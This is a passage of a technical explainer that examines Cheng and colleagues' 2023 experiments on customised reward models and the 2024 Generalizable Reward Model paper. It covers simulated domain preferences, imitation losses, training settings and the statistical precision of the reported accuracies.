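| Label | What the speaker loves |
|---|---|
| Academy | Exploring new places with friends |
| Business | Time with family and close friends |
| Entertainment | Laughter, above all at the speaker's own expense |
| Literature&Art | The poetry of raindrops on a window |
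| Normal | The smell of cut grass in summer |

To train the Literature&Art model, the team marked the sentence about raindrops as preferred and paired it with each of the other four answers. Each query thus gave four pairs, and 13,000 queries gave 52,000. The Entertainment model used the same five answers, but the sentence about laughter was the preferred response in all four pairs. Each of the four domains has 52,000 pairs, for a total of 208,000.

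The four domains have contradictory preferences by construction. Each query produces 16 pairs across the domains. Twelve of these come from six comparisons between two domains' answers, each included twice with opposite labels. The other four compare each domain's answer with the Normal one. A single reward model trained on all 16 pairs could learn to score Normal answers low, but it could not satisfy both labels in the contradictory pairs, so separate models are necessary. These contradictions are an artificial version of the disagreement between users that a shared score averages out.

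The team again set aside 5% of the queries for testing. The repository stores all the answers to a query as one item, so the split keeps them together. In each domain, this left about 12,350 queries (49,400 pairs) for training and 650 queries (2,600 pairs) for testing. Each preferred response appears in four pairs, so the training set contains only about 12,350 different preferred responses. If the customised stage includes the imitation loss, one pass over the pairs applies that loss to each preferred response four times.

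### What the simulation leaves out

An answer counts as preferred in Business because ChatGPT wrote it while playing a manager. No real researcher, manager, comedian or poet compared any of these answers. The preference accuracy of a Business model therefore measures how often it identifies the answer ChatGPT wrote as a manager. Recognising a style is part of learning a person's preferences, but when the question is about economics, a real manager might well prefer the researcher's answer because it contains more information.

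Sometimes the role hardly shows in the response. In the example, the Academy and Business sentences are nearly interchangeable, and nothing about exploring new places with friends suggests a researcher. Yet the Academy sentence is labelled better in one domain and worse in the other. A reward model can get such pairs right only by chance or by picking up very faint patterns in how ChatGPT wrote under each set of instructions. Roles are more obvious in longer answers. For example, when ChatGPT described the economic system of the United States as a talk-show host, it compared the system to a sandwich.

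The team's statistics suggest that a reward model could not do well by length alone when comparing answers from two domains, since average length ranges only from 137 words in Business to 145 in Academy. The domains differ more in readability. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, Academy averages 51, Business 53, Literature&Art 61 and Entertainment 65. Academy and Business answers are therefore probably harder to tell from each other than from Entertainment answers.

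These statistics don't include the Normal answers, which may be much easier to spot. An older model wrote them without a role to play, and some are shorter. On the American economy, the Normal answer has about 70 words, while the other four have more than 100 each. A quarter of the pairs in each domain have a Normal answer as the rejected response, so a reward model could get many of these pairs right on the customised test by using length or the older model's style, without learning anything about business or literature.

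The Normal answers also complicate the comparison of base models. They come from Alpaca-7B's training data, so Alpaca-7B had learned to reproduce the answers that the four domains reject, whereas imitation in the general and customised stages always uses preferred responses. A poor result for Alpaca-7B would therefore be weak evidence about whether imitating preferred responses is harmful. The general stage also overlaps with the customised data, because GPT-4-LLM uses the same 52,000 instructions from which the team drew its 13,000 queries. A model trained on all three general datasets has already seen most of the customised queries, including those in the test set, though with different answers.

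For personalisation, the larger gap is that the dataset represents domains rather than individual people. The two film critics who want different kinds of list would both belong to Entertainment or Literature&Art, so the dataset would represent them as one user with one consistent style. The simulated labels also follow a fixed rule, so they lack the noise that arises when real people change their minds or make mistakes in comparing answers.

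The customised data consists of 49,400 pairs. This is small next to the millions of comparisons used in 2021, but it is nearly a thousand times the fifty that *One Adapts to Any* allows for a new user, and more than half the size of the entire Helpful and Harmless dataset. Results from training on so much customised data may not carry over to a person who has made a few dozen choices.

### Training settings and two versions of the customised stage

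Each training text combines the query and one response into a short conversation between a human and an assistant. The maximum length is 512 tokens. The program cuts longer texts from the left, which removes part of the query and keeps as much of the response as possible. It adds padding tokens on the right of shorter texts.

Cheng and colleagues tested these choices, and the choice of hidden state for the reward head, by training LLaMA-7B on Helpful and Harmless. Using the last token's hidden state gave the best accuracy on all the test sets. Taking the maximum of each hidden-state dimension across the text was the worst option, and averaging the hidden states also did less well. Using an added end-of-sentence marker, just one position after the last token, was clearly worse too. The team suspects that the marker had never appeared in LLaMA's pretraining and that training on so few pairs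 was not enough to make it useful.

The direction of cutting also mattered. Cutting from the right, which can remove the end of the response, gave the lowest accuracy on Helpful and Harmless. Putting the filler tokens on the left made little difference there but lowered accuracy on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, on which the model had not trained. The team attributes these results to the way LLaMA was pretrained, which fits filler on the right and cuts on the left.

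The published settings for the customised stage conflict. In the paper, Cheng and colleagues report the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for both the general and the customised stage, and a batch size of 64. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the batch size is the number of pairs behind each update.) The instructions in the team's code repository, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, use different values for the customised stage:

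| Setting | Paper, both stages | Repository, general stage | Repository, customised stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Warm-up updates | – | 100 | 0 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of pairs per update can be calculated from the repository's commands, which don't list it directly. They run on eight processors, each handling one pair at a time, and add up the results of several rounds before updating the weights. The general stage uses eight rounds, which gives 8 × 1 × 8 = 64 pairs, and the customised stage uses 32, which gives 256. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) spell out the same calculation in the code for *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, a later project with the same first author. That code also trains LLaMA-7B reward models with 64 pairs per update and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which supports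 the figure of 64 for the general stage.

With 49,400 pairs, the paper's settings give about 772 updates, while the repository's give 193, each with a tenth of the learning rate. Under an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps the size of each step roughly in line with the learning rate, the repository's version could move the weights about a fortieth as far in total. This is a rough estimate, because steps in different directions partly cancel out, but a difference of this size could easily affect how much general ability the model loses.

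The team presents the repository's command as the way to reproduce its results, so the smaller learning rate may have produced the published figures. But the team may also have changed the command after writing the paper. Someone repeating the experiment would have to run both versions and see which comes closer to the reported accuracies.

### What an imitation coefficient of 0.1 means

The paper leaves a similar uncertainty about μ. Because μ multiplies the imitation loss, whose size depends on how the program combines the token losses, a value of 0.1 doesn't necessarily give imitation a tenth of the influence of ranking. The paper's formula adds up the losses of all the tokens in the prompt and the preferred response, but many programs average them instead. For example, the documentation of OLMo-core, a language-model library, lists the average as the default for its *lm head*, which computes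 the next-token loss.

Suppose the ranking loss for a pair is 0.4, which means that the model gives the correct choice a probability of 67%. The prompt and preferred response together have 200 tokens, about right for a short instruction and an answer of 145 words, and the average loss per token is 1. The figures for the token losses are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the method:

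| Method | Imitation loss | Imitation term at μ = 0.1 | Ranking loss as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 200 | 20 | 2% |
| Average over tokens | 1 | 0.1 | 80% |

Even at μ = 0.1, imitation makes up nearly the whole loss with the sum, whereas ranking dominates with the average. At μ = 1, the ranking loss would be 0.2% of the total with the sum and 29% with the average. For this pair, μ would have to be 0.0005 with the sum to give the same balance as μ = 0.1 with the average.

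No single conversion works for the whole dataset, because the sum grows with the length of the text. If the ten-word sentence about raindrops and its prompt came to 30 tokens with the same average loss, the imitation term at μ = 0.1 would be 3 instead of 20. Summing gives long answers more influence over training than short ones. Averaging gives each text the same weight, so each token in a short answer counts for more than a token in a long one.

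A loss's effect on the weights depends on more than its size. A pretrained model already predicts ordinary English fairly well, and much of its remaining loss comes from words that no model could predict with certainty. This loss can stay high without moving the weights consistently in any direction. A ranking loss of 0.4 might come from a distinction that the model can still learn, in which case it would affect the weights more than its size suggests. Comparing the gradients (the direction and 

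size of the change each loss produces in the shared weights) would measure their influence better, but the paper does not report them.

It is not clear which method the team's program used, because the commands in the repository set μ through lm_loss_coeff but the accompanying instructions do not explain whether it multiplies a sum or an average. Cheng and colleagues report that adding imitation with μ = 0.1 in the customised stage barely changed accuracy on the customised pairs. That would be somewhat surprising if imitation supplied 98% of the loss, and easier to understand if it supplied 20%. This is weak evidence, since a large loss can have a small effect, and the published value of 0.1 could weight imitation very differently in another program.

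## What the 2023 experiments support

Cheng and colleagues' customised reward models were clearly more accurate when first trained on general preferences. To protect a model's general ability during the customised stage, the team also recommends adding an imitation loss and using more varied general data beforehand. The published accuracies give little support for the imitation loss. More varied data did help, but mainly on the kinds of data it contained.

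The table shows preference accuracy in per cent for models built on LLaMA-7B, averaged over the four domains. Numbers joined by an arrow are the accuracy before and after the customised stage. The Helpful and Harmless column uses the geometric mean of the two halves of that dataset.

| General stage | Customised stage | Helpful and Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | Customised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
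| None | Ranking only | 51.50 | 52.78 | 67.35 | 77.89 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Ranking only | 72.76 → 71.98 | 64.02 → 60.67 | 90.81 → 85.37 | 83.07 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Imitation, μ = 0.1 | 72.76 → 72.06 | 64.02 → 60.75 | 90.81 → 84.60 | 82.92 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Imitation, μ = 1 | 72.76 → 72.37 | 64.02 → 61.59 | 90.81 → 84.78 | 78.94 |
| Helpful and Harmless, imitation at μ = 0.1 | Ranking only | 72.17 → 71.76 | 59.29 → 58.46 | 87.74 → 77.58 | 81.95 |
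| Helpful and Harmless, imitation at μ = 1 | Ranking only | 71.48 → 70.66 | 57.77 → 57.17 | 90.33 → 72.05 | 81.69 |
| All three datasets | Ranking only | 72.85 → 72.38 | 71.34 → 67.99 | 96.84 → 96.54 | 82.16 |
| All three datasets | Imitation, μ = 0.1 | 72.85 → 72.41 | 71.34 → 67.68 | 96.84 → 96.45 | 82.13 |

A single reward model shared by all four domains could not have averaged more than 62.5% on the customised pairs. Some of the labels contradict each other, so any one model gets at least six of the 16 pairs from each query wrong (barring ties) and at most 10 right. Every version in the table scored much higher, so the separate models must have learned something specific to their domains.

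### The gain from the general stage

With LLaMA-7B, the general stage raised average customised accuracy from 77.89% to 83.07%, or about 23% fewer errors. Accuracy rose in every domain, by 7.1 points in Academy, 5.8 in Business, 4.8 in Literature&Art and 3.0 in Entertainment. The gains were largest in the domains where the model had done worst without a general stage.

Without the general stage, the customised models performed close to chance on Helpful and Harmless and on WebGPT, as expected for models that had never trained on such judgments. They averaged 67% on GPT-4-LLM, but results varied widely between models. The Academy model, trained only to prefer the answers ChatGPT gave as a researcher, agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 84% of pairs, while the Entertainment model agreed on only 42%. A customised stage alone can therefore produce strong preferences about unfamiliar text, but whether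 these match the general labels depends on the domain.

The model with a general stage got more training than the one without. Its reward head had already been trained on about 91,000 general pairs, while the other model had only one pass over about 49,400 customised pairs to train a new reward head. Some of the gain could come from this extra practice at ranking, whatever the pairs were about. A second or third pass over the customised pairs would have tested this, but the team made only one pass in every experiment.

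Training on all three general datasets gave slightly lower customised accuracy than training on Helpful and Harmless alone, even though it involved more training. This suggests that extra training is not the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the general data matters as well as its quantity. The reward head may also have learned all it could from extra training before it reached the additional data.

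### The instruction-tuned base model

The team expected Alpaca-7B to make a better base than LLaMA-7B because it had already learned to follow instructions. Without a general stage, the two scored almost the same on customised pairs, at 77.91% and 77.89%. After a general stage on Helpful and Harmless, Alpaca reached 80.35% and LLaMA 83.07%. Alpaca also lost more general ability in the customised stage, falling from 71.10% to 69.66% on Helpful and Harmless, while LLaMA fell from 72.76% to 71.98%.

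Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to the GPT-3 answers it was trained on, which made preferences harder to learn. It seems less likely that the cause was Alpaca having learned to write the Normal answers, which all four domains reject. That should have hurt most when Alpaca trained directly on the customised pairs, but there it did as well as LLaMA. The problem seems to be that Alpaca gained less from the general stage, 2.4 points compared with LLaMA's 5.2. Cheng and colleagues also note that Alpaca was still improving when its general training on all three datasets ended, so more passes might have narrowed the gap.

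On GPT-4-LLM, Alpaca was the better base, with an average accuracy of 89.03% after the customised stage, against 85.37% for LLaMA. The team attributes this to Alpaca's training, which used the same instructions as GPT-4-LLM. The experiment gives a reason to test an instruction-tuned base before adopting it, but a single pair of 7-billion-parameter models can't show that instruction tuning generally harms reward models.

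### How precise the accuracies are

Cheng and colleagues report one result for each setting. They give no error bars and don't mention repeated runs or random seeds, so readers have to estimate the noise themselves.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 83% accuracy on the roughly 2,600 test pairs in each domain, that is 0.74 percentage points. However, the pairs are not independent. The four pairs from each query have the same preferred response, so a model that fails to recognise the style of that response may get several of them wrong. For questions that come in groups, Miller uses a larger standard error:

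SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here s_ic is 1 if the model is right on pair i of query c and 0 if it is wrong, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The added term grows as results within a query become more positively correlated. If all four pairs from a query always had the same result, the test would contain only 650 independent observations, and the standard error would double to 1.47 points. The true standard error probably lies between 0.74 and 1.47 points. In three real cases with groups of different sizes, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05.

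Averaging over the four domains reduces the noise less than averaging four independent tests would, because all four use the same queries. Anyone with the individual results could measure the error directly by resampling whole queries, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with groups of paraphrased questions.

Comparing two models on the same test cancels part of the noise, because both tend to find the same pairs difficult. If their results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

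√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

Each model's score has a standard error of 0.74 points, so the standard error of the difference is 1.05 points when the correlation ρ between their results is 0, and 0.33 when ρ is 0.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than usual. Two customised models that started from the same general reward model probably have highly correlated results, but ρ can't be calculated from the published averages.

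These formulas don't account for the randomness of training. A second run with the data in a different order might end half a point higher or lower, and measuring that variation would require repeated runs. But a gain of 5.2 points that appears in all four domains is unlikely to be chance. Differences of a few tenths of a point are much less reliable.

### Imitation in the customised stage

With ranking loss alone, the customised stage lowered accuracy on Helpful and Harmless by 0.78 points, so even a perfect remedy for forgetting could have improved the final result by only about that much. If the published results came from the smaller learning rate in the code for *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, the smaller updates may be one reason the forgetting was mild.

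Nearly all the drop in accuracy was on the helpful pairs, where the average fell from 73.00% to 71.35%. The average on the harmless pairs hardly changed, from 72.53% to 72.63%. The Entertainment model was the exception, falling to 70.80% on the harmless pairs.

Cheng and colleagues report that an imitation loss with μ = 0.1 left customised accuracy nearly unchanged and "significantly enhanced" the preservation of general ability. The final results support the first claim, since customised accuracy was 82.92% with imitation and 83.07% without. They give little support to the second, because imitation raised accuracy by only 0.08 points on both Helpful and Harmless (from 71.98% to 72.06%) and WebGPT, and lowered it by 0.77 points on GPT-4-LLM.

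On Helpful and Harmless, the four domain models together made 14 more correct judgments with imitation than without it, out of about 18,650. That total is inferred from the published percentages, which move in steps of about 0.04 points. This implies about 2,350 helpfulness pairs and 2,310 harmlessness pairs in the test, all judged by each model. If the versions with and without imitation disagreed on just 1% of judgments, chance alone would produce a net difference with a standard deviation of about 14.

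In the main text, the team uses the Business domain to illustrate the effect of μ. There, final accuracy on Helpful and Harmless was 71.76% with μ = 0.1 and 71.82% without imitation. It rose noticeably only at μ = 1, to 72.60%, but customised accuracy in Business then fell from 78.16% to 72.75%.

Across all four domains, μ = 1 raised Helpful and Harmless accuracy by 0.39 points and lowered customised accuracy by 4.13 points. That is about 73 more correct general judgments out of 18,650, and about 430 more wrong customised ones out of 10,400. The drop in customised accuracy was largest in Literature&Art, at 6.4 points, and smallest in Entertainment, at 2.2. With Alpaca as the base model, μ = 1 lowered accuracy from 69.66% to 68.89% on Helpful and Harmless and from 80.35% to 77.80% on customised pairs, but raised it from 58.16% to 62.35% on WebGPT. Whether μ = 1 improves general accuracy therefore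 depends on the base model and the test.

The team's claim may rest more on its training curves than on these final values. The curves track accuracy during the customised stage, and the repository's command tests the model after every update. Imitation could slow forgetting for part of the run even if both versions finish at about the same level, which would help a developer who stops training early. However, the team chose μ = 0.1 by comparing results on the test sets, without a separate validation set, so the choice may partly reflect chance.

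Even a clear gap between the curves would not by itself show that imitation protects general accuracy. A model that learns less from the customised pairs usually forgets less too, and at μ = 1 the model clearly learned less. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have had the same effect without imitation. Testing for protection would require comparing the versions at equal customised accuracy, for example by stopping the ranking-only model when it reached 78.94% and checking whether its general accuracy was still below 72.37%. Cheng and colleagues do not make this comparison.

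### Imitation in the general stage

In the 2021 experiments, ranking and imitation worked best together in the general stage. In the 2023 experiments, adding imitation to training on Helpful and Harmless lowered LLaMA's accuracy on that dataset from 72.76% to 72.17% at μ = 0.1 and 71.48% at μ = 1. Its accuracy on WebGPT, which measures transfer to another dataset, fell from 64.02% to 59.29% and 57.77%, respectively. When the general stage used all three datasets, μ = 1 made no difference on Helpful and Harmless and little on the other two.

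These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, which came from millions of general pairs and from models trained with imitation in both stages.

The team says that the models trained with imitation still kept their general ability better, judged by how far accuracy fell during the customised stage. This is true at μ = 0.1, where final accuracy on Helpful and Harmless was down 0.41 points, compared with 0.78 without imitation. But that model started with lower accuracy and also ended slightly lower, at 71.76%. At μ = 1, accuracy fell by 0.82 points, no better than without imitation.

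The models with imitation in the general stage lost far more accuracy on GPT-4-LLM, ending at 77.58% and 72.05% instead of 85.37%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imitating the answers in Helpful and Harmless had moved the model away from the kind of text in GPT-4-LLM. Customised accuracy also fell by more than a point at both settings, so imitation in this stage reduced accuracy on both kinds of preference and had no clear benefit.

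### More varied general data

Using all three datasets in the general stage, instead of only Helpful and Harmless, produced much higher final accuracy on two of the general tests. After the customised stage, the models averaged 67.99% instead of 60.67% on WebGPT, and 96.54% instead of 85.37% on GPT-4-LLM. Customised accuracy was 0.9 points lower, mostly because of a 2.2-point drop in Business, although Academy gained half a point.

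The models trained on all three datasets had already seen WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, so their higher accuracy comes partly from that earlier training. On WebGPT, all of the advantage comes from it, since both kinds of model lost 3.35 points in the customised stage. On GPT-4-LLM, the models trained on all three datasets lost only 0.3 points, while the others lost 5.4, so the varied data seems to have helped the models retain what they had learned.

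Helpful and Harmless gives the fairest comparison, because both kinds of model had trained on it. The models with more varied data ended 0.40 points higher, at 72.38%. That gain is about the same as the one from imitation at μ = 1, with less than a quarter of the loss in customised accuracy, but both gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Adding imitation at μ = 0.1 to the varied data changed the average by 0.03 points, so combining the team's two recommended methods gave no clear extra gain.

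A final accuracy seven points higher is useful to a developer who needs a model to judge answers like those in WebGPT, whatever explains the difference. The WebGPT test is small, though. Nearly all its published percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 656, which suggests a test of that size and would give a single model a standard error of about 1.9 points. Testing whether varied data protects general preferences more broadly would have required another general dataset that neither kind of model had trained on.

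Results with Alpaca show why varied training data might matter. Trained on GPT-4-LLM alone, it reached 96.65% accuracy on that dataset and 61.35% on helpfulness, but only 43.46% on harmlessness. Training on GPT-4's ratings of answer quality had taught it to choose the more harmful response more often than not. Trained on WebGPT alone, it reached 81.05% on GPT-4-LLM but only 65.85% on WebGPT itself, so the team considers GPT-4-LLM's comparisons easier. High accuracy on one general dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model has learned general preferences.

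### When the preferred answers are the Normal ones

The team also trained models for a fifth domain, in which the Normal answer to each query ranks above ChatGPT's four role-played answers. The four-domain averages exclude these models. The models are the paper's clearest case of customised training that conflicts with general preferences.

| General stage | Customised stage | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | Normal pairs |
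|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ranking only | 38.26 | 26.09 | 90.58 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Ranking only | 64.02 → 39.02 | 90.81 → 33.05 | 92.10 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Imitation, μ = 0.1 | 64.02 → 39.63 | 90.81 → 30.12 | 91.68 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Imitation, μ = 1 | 64.02 → 36.28 | 90.81 → 23.69 | 90.32 |
| All three datasets | Ranking only | 71.34 → 43.90 | 96.84 → 78.50 | 91.98 |

With a general stage on Helpful and Harmless, accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.81% to 33.05%. Forgetting alone would have left accuracy at about 50%, so the lower figure means the model systematically gave higher scores to the answers that GPT-4 had rated lower.

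The likely reason is that the Normal answers came from GPT-3.5, so they are probably among the answers that GPT-4 usually rated below its own. Peng, Li and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* that GPT-4's answers also tended to be longer. If the customised stage taught the model to prefer shorter answers in the older style, the model would favour GPT-3.5's answers over GPT-4's.

Adding the imitation loss reduced accuracy on GPT-4-LLM further, to 30.12% at μ = 0.1 and 23.69% at μ = 1. The preferred responses in this domain are the Normal answers, which conflict with general preferences. The imitation loss trains the model to write the same kind of text that the ranking loss trains it to favour, so it is unlikely to preserve those general preferences.

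More varied general data preserved the model's general preferences much better. Accuracy on GPT-4-LLM was still 78.50% after the customised stage, and accuracy on the Normal pairs was practically the same as before, at 91.98%. The two sets of labels are compatible because the customised pairs compare Normal answers only with ChatGPT's role-played ones, never with GPT-4's. A model can consistently rank GPT-4's answer first, the Normal answer second and a poem by ChatGPT last. The model trained only on Helpful and Harmless had never learned to rank GPT-4's answers above GPT-3.5's on these instructions, so nothing in its general training kept the new preference from generalising too far.

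In the run where GPT-4-LLM accuracy fell by nearly 58 points, the geometric mean on Helpful and Harmless fell by only about two, from 72.76% to 70.71%. Someone who used Helpful and Harmless as the only general test would have concluded that the model had kept its general ability.

If a user preferred the older answers, part of the drop on GPT-4-LLM would be correct learning, but that preference seems to be uncommon. In a test on 252 instructions, Peng and colleagues found that human raters judged a LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's answers more helpful than Alpaca in 54% of cases and less helpful in 20%. The drop on WebGPT is harder to explain as correct learning, because someone who likes plain answers to Alpaca's instructions wouldn't necessarily choose the less accurate answer to a factual question.

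The general stage did not stop the model from learning the conflicting preference. Accuracy on the Normal pairs was 90.58% without it and 92.10% with it, whereas in the 2021 experiment with ranked symbols, a badly conflicting first stage was worse than none. The 49,400 customised pairs are ample data to override what the model learned before, but fifty pairs might not be enough.

### Small datasets, real people and trained language models

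Every customised model in the experiments trained on all the pairs in its domain, so the results don't show how accuracy depends on the number of customised examples. The training curves don't show this either, because they track a model that has seen 64 pairs after one update in the paper's settings, while a developer with only 64 pairs could go through them many times or use a higher learning rate. A direct test would train separate models on 50, 500 and 5,000 pairs, each with and without a general stage. The 2021 results, in which the gain was larger with 500 pairs than with 5,000, suggest that the benefit would grow as customised data became scarcer. It is unknown whether that also holds for preferences that differ from the majority's.

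The customised tests also didn't use any real person's preferences. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, used text summaries whose preference labels record which annotator made each choice. They trained a model of the user jointly with the reward model or language model, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They report that the personalised versions matched individual preferences better than the non-personalised ones.

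In the 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues also did not use the reward model's scores to choose between answers or to train a language model, so nobody knows whether a Business reward model with 78% accuracy would lead to answers that managers like better. Zeng and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2023 study, later found that better-calibrated reward models tended to produce better-aligned language models, but Cheng and colleagues report no calibration results. An imitation loss that barely changes accuracy on a fixed test could still affect how reliable the scores are when used to train a language model.

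## Text-generation losses as protection for reward models, from 2024

Imitation did little for the customised reward models of 2023. A year later, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, reported clear gains from a similar loss in a different setting. They trained reward models in a single stage on general preference pairs and then tested them on pairs from other datasets. Their design, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the base model's language head, which is the output layer that predicts the next token, and adds a reward head that uses the same hidden states. The training loss is

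(1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

where L_reward is the ranking loss, L_reg is a text-generation loss on the language head, and α is its weight, normally 0.01. Askell and colleagues had already combined ranking with imitation in 2021. The 2024 paper adds a theory of why a text loss should help, and tests of how well the scores hold up when a language model is optimised to raise them.

### How a new reward head distorts old features

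The theory starts from the fact that the reward head's weights are random when training begins. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) how a random head can damage the pretrained network below it.

To see the mechanism, suppose a network computes one feature from two inputs, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a head weight v to get a score. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct score is 2(x₁ + x₂). The ideal solution is to set v to 2 and leave b₁ and b₂ unchanged. But v starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training therefore changes v and b₁ until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60 if the steps are very small, while b₂ stays at 1. The training examples now get the right scores, but a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 scores 1.25 instead of 2.

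Neither smaller steps nor stopping early would have helped, because v never rises above 1.25. Training the head alone first would have given v = 2 and correct scores everywhere. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and call the effect feature distortion.

They also tested it on ten image-recognition tasks. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 85% accuracy on images like those in training and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network worked best, beating ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on unfamiliar images. Ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training only the head when the pretrained features were poor or the new images were close to the training set.

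### From an adversary to an imitation loss

If a reward model must go on predicting text, its hidden states can't drift too far from what pretraining produced. To decide which text loss to use, Yang and colleagues imagine an adversary, a language model π that seeks high scores. They train the reward model r to minimise

L_reward(r) + γ max_π J(r, π), where J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the original language model, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from it. J is large when π can raise its score without moving far from π_ref, so it penalises the reward model for scores that are easy to exploit. The argument then has four steps.

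1. The best π for a given r has a known formula, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x).
2. Substitute this expression for r in a share of the ranking loss. Both responses have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.
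3. Substitute it in the adversarial term. The maximum of J is the average of β log Z(x), which equals r − β log(π\*/π_ref) for any response. If the response is the preferred one, and preferred responses have an average score of zero, this leaves −β log π\*(y_good|x) plus a constant, which is an imitation loss.
4. Replace π\* with the language head, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up over all possible responses.

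Fixing the average score at zero in step 3 stops the model from lowering J indefinitely by subtracting a constant from every score, which would not change the ranking loss.

The derivation stops being a proof at the fourth step, because π\* depends entirely on the scores, while the language head is connected to them only through shared hidden states. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss suggested by the same derivation, which raises the scores of preferred responses, has no language head and leaves out Z(x). With 40,000 training pairs, this loss made almost no difference, while the text loss made a large difference. The benefit of the text loss therefore probably comes from its effect on the hidden states and not from resistance to the adversary.

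The imitation loss they actually use has an unusual form:

L_SFT = −log σ(β log π(y_good|x))

Let ℓ be the ordinary next-token loss, summed over the preferred response. The new loss is log(1 + e^(βℓ)), and its slope with respect to ℓ is βσ(βℓ). The experiments use β = 0.1. For a 200-token response with an average loss of 1 per token, ℓ is 200 and the new loss is 20, almost exactly a tenth of the ordinary one. The slope is about 0.1 for such a response and falls towards 0.05 for text the model can already predict almost perfectly. The formula therefore shrinks the ordinary loss's gradient by a factor of 10 to 20, and α = 0.01 has about the same effect as an ordinary imitation loss with a weight of 0.001.

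The team's comparison is consistent with this calculation. On the HHH-Alignment test, the ordinary loss with α = 0.001 scored slightly higher than the new form, at 80.2% against 79.8% with 400,000 pairs and 80.7% against 78.7% with 40,000. With α = 0.005 it scored lower, at 77.6% and 72.4%. The team kept the new form because it could use the same value of α as the DPO losses.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

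The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between answers to a fixed set of questions. The table shows preference accuracy in per cent for reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. "Frozen" means only the reward head was trained, and "ordinary" means the model was trained with ranking loss alone.

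| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
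| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback. With 40,000 pairs, it added 8.4 and 2.7 points respectively. On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000.

The frozen models give the best evidence of feature distortion. With 8,000 pairs, the ordinary model scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen model on familiar pairs but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, the same pattern as in the image experiments. With more data, the ordinary model scored higher on HHH-Alignment too. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen model had a larger, nonlinear reward head.

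Frozen features also did well in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a paper on reward models for images and text. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched a linear head on frozen features only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. On another, full fine-tuning was still behind at 32 billion parameters, although the team had stopped that run early.

Some text losses worked better than others. With 40,000 pairs, the DPO version reached only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, 1.3 points above the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suggest the gain was small because the DPO term comes from the ranking loss, while the imitation term comes from the adversary. A simpler explanation is that the DPO loss mostly repeats the comparison the reward head is already learning.

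GRM also raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2% to 78.3% on RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models. More than half of that gain came from the reasoning category, where the score rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence, reached 79.7% in the same category without a text loss. With the 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 pairs, an average of three ordinary reward models scored 71.0%, against 71.5% for the best GRM. GRM's advantage over other remedies is therefore sometimes much smaller than its advantage over using none. Each figure is a single score without error bars.

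### Scores under pressure

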